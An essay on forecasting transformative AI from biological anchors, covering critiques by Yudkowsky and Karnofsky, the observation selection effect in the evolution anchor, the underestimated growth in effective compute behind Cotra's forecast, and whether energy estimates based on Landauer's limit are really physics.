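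Yudkowsky's reason is that brains and machines use computation too differently. Someone building a spreadsheet program on a computer that ran at 100 steps per second might need a billion processors working in parallel, but that wouldn't mean spreadsheets inherently take that much computation. He also points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, and asks whether we should therefore expect human-level AI as soon as technology can supply 20 watts.

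In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, defends a more limited use of the anchors. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful. He argues that if a wasteful way of training AI would work with a certain amount of computation, then by the time people can afford that much, somebody will probably have succeeded, either in that way or in a cheaper one. This argument assumes that the wasteful method would work, but not that the AI that eventually succeeds will resemble the brain.

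Yudkowsky suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3, trained with the techniques of the time, would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4. AI has since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts in Karnofsky's favour. But developers also changed how they train their models, especially by adding reinforcement learning, so nobody has tested exactly the design Yudkowsky had in mind.

Karnofsky also addressed the brain's 20 watts. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had kept improving as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and if it were beginning to succeed at vision and speech as it came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's power. He would also want there to be no better measure than power, but he thinks computation is better. These conditions concern machines, the second system in the analogy,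 and Norton says that a good analogical inference needs a fact about the second system. Such facts make the brain's figure more informative than it would be alone, though "insect-like" is a loose description that fits some machines much better than others.

### Evolution may have been lucky

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised another problem in their 2012 paper *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* Even if intelligent life evolved on only one suitable planet in a trillion, its members would still see that evolution had succeeded on their planet, because nobody would live on the others to notice the failures. Because of this observation selection effect, evolution's success on Earth may be poor evidence of how often evolution produces intelligent life.

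If only a fraction p of such histories produce intelligence, someone who reran evolution until it worked would need, on average,

10⁴¹ / p FLOP

If p is one in a thousand, this is 10⁴⁴ FLOP. If it is one in a trillion, it is 10⁵³ FLOP, and even chips at Forethought's version of Landauer's limit would use the Sun's entire output for more than three months. The evolution anchor is still an existence proof, but it proves only that 10⁴¹ FLOP was enough once, perhaps with a lot of luck. The lifetime anchor doesn't have this problem, since billions of children have learned to talk.

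Shulman and Bostrom suggest looking at animals that are not our ancestors. Octopuses and crows evolved considerable intelligence separately from us, and we would have been here to observe the Earth even if they hadn't. Their abilities are therefore better evidence than ours that intelligence evolves fairly easily. But octopuses share an ancestor with us that already had nerve cells, so they don't help us judge how likely nerve cells were to appear.

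The size of the effect also depends on how we should reason from the fact that we exist, which philosophers have not settled. According to the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist. In a large universe, those observers will all find that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rare that is. According to the self-indication assumption, we should also favour theories on which more observers exist, which makes it more likely that intelligence evolves easily.

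For AI research the problem is smaller than the formula suggests. Engineers don't have to wait for nerve cells to appear by chance, because they can study existing ones. Neural networks, for example, began as a loose imitation of neurons. The selection effect mostly increases the computation needed to repeat evolution blindly, which nobody plans to do.

### Where the forecast went wrong

By February 2026, Alexander no longer considered a date in the 2050s plausible. Most of the forecasts he took seriously ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and Cotra had already moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. The error came mainly from underestimating growth in effective training compute, not from the anchors. Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow about 3.6-fold each year. According to the figures Alexander uses, it grew 10.7-fold a year, because computation grew 3.6-fold and software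 became 3 times more efficient. Growing by 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the lower rate and 12 at the higher one.

Most of the difference came from software, which Cotra had expected to improve by about 30% a year. She had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, fell 44-fold in seven years, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. Alexander explains that efficiency improves more slowly on easy tasks such as AlexNet's than at the frontier of AI. So a premise based on similarity did make the forecast less accurate, but the similarity was between two kinds of AI. Cotra had warned that she had spent the least time on the software estimate.

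The choice of anchors affected the forecast surprisingly little. Alexander reports that keeping only the brain anchor, with tasks that take hours to days, barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Exponential growth also makes the forecast date insensitive to errors in the compute requirement. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error moves the date by only about a year, and even the 17 orders of magnitude between the lifetime and evolution anchors would move it by less than 17 years. Energy estimates are more sensitive, because a tenfold error in the computation required changes the energy tenfold.

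In 2023, Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up AI research, which moved the median to 2043. John Crox later updated it with newer growth figures and got 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current opinion, but people who hold that opinion have seen the same growth figures, so the agreement is weak evidence that the anchors are right.

### Is it still physics?

A defender of the arguments from physical limits could say that nothing about them is hidden or unusual, because all applied physics needs measured inputs. To work out how far a car will go on a tank of petrol, an engineer needs its drag coefficient, which comes from a wind tunnel and not from Newton's laws. Galileo needed the Moon's diameter to estimate the height of its mountains. Even Landauer's formula gives a number of joules only once someone has measured the temperature. The defender could conclude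 that, since nobody calls these calculations analogies, an estimate that uses a measurement of the brain shouldn't be called one either.

This is a good defence of authors who state their estimate openly, as Erdil and Besiroglu do, because a reader who disagrees can substitute another number. But the engineer measures the drag of the car in question, or of one just like it, usually to within a few per cent. The brain estimate comes from a different system, and Carlsmith's plausible range for it covers four orders of magnitude.

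The opposite view is that calling the result physics is misleading, because nearly all the uncertainty in it comes from the borrowed number. Boltzmann's constant has had an exact value by definition since 2019, and room temperature is easy to measure. In Stiefel and Coggan's equation, replacing their detailed simulation of the brain with Carlsmith's central estimate reduces the energy by a factor of about 400 million without changing the physics. A reader who hears that physics rules out superintelligence on present computers will probably trust the claim as much as the laws of thermodynamics, when it deserves only as much trust as the simulation.

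That criticism is fair when applied to Stiefel and Coggan, to Krauss, and to about half of Forethought's estimate of headroom. It goes too far as a general rule, because a rough number is enough when the margin is large. The claim that sunlight could power more virtual workers than there are people has such a margin, so it would be odd to reject it because the number came from a brain.

We would no longer need to borrow the number if we knew how many bits human-like thought has to erase. Sandberg points out that Landauer's limit would then give a real minimum for the energy an AI needs, unless the AI used reversible computing. But we would have to understand intelligence to know how many bits that is, and by then, he says, "the question is moot anyway."
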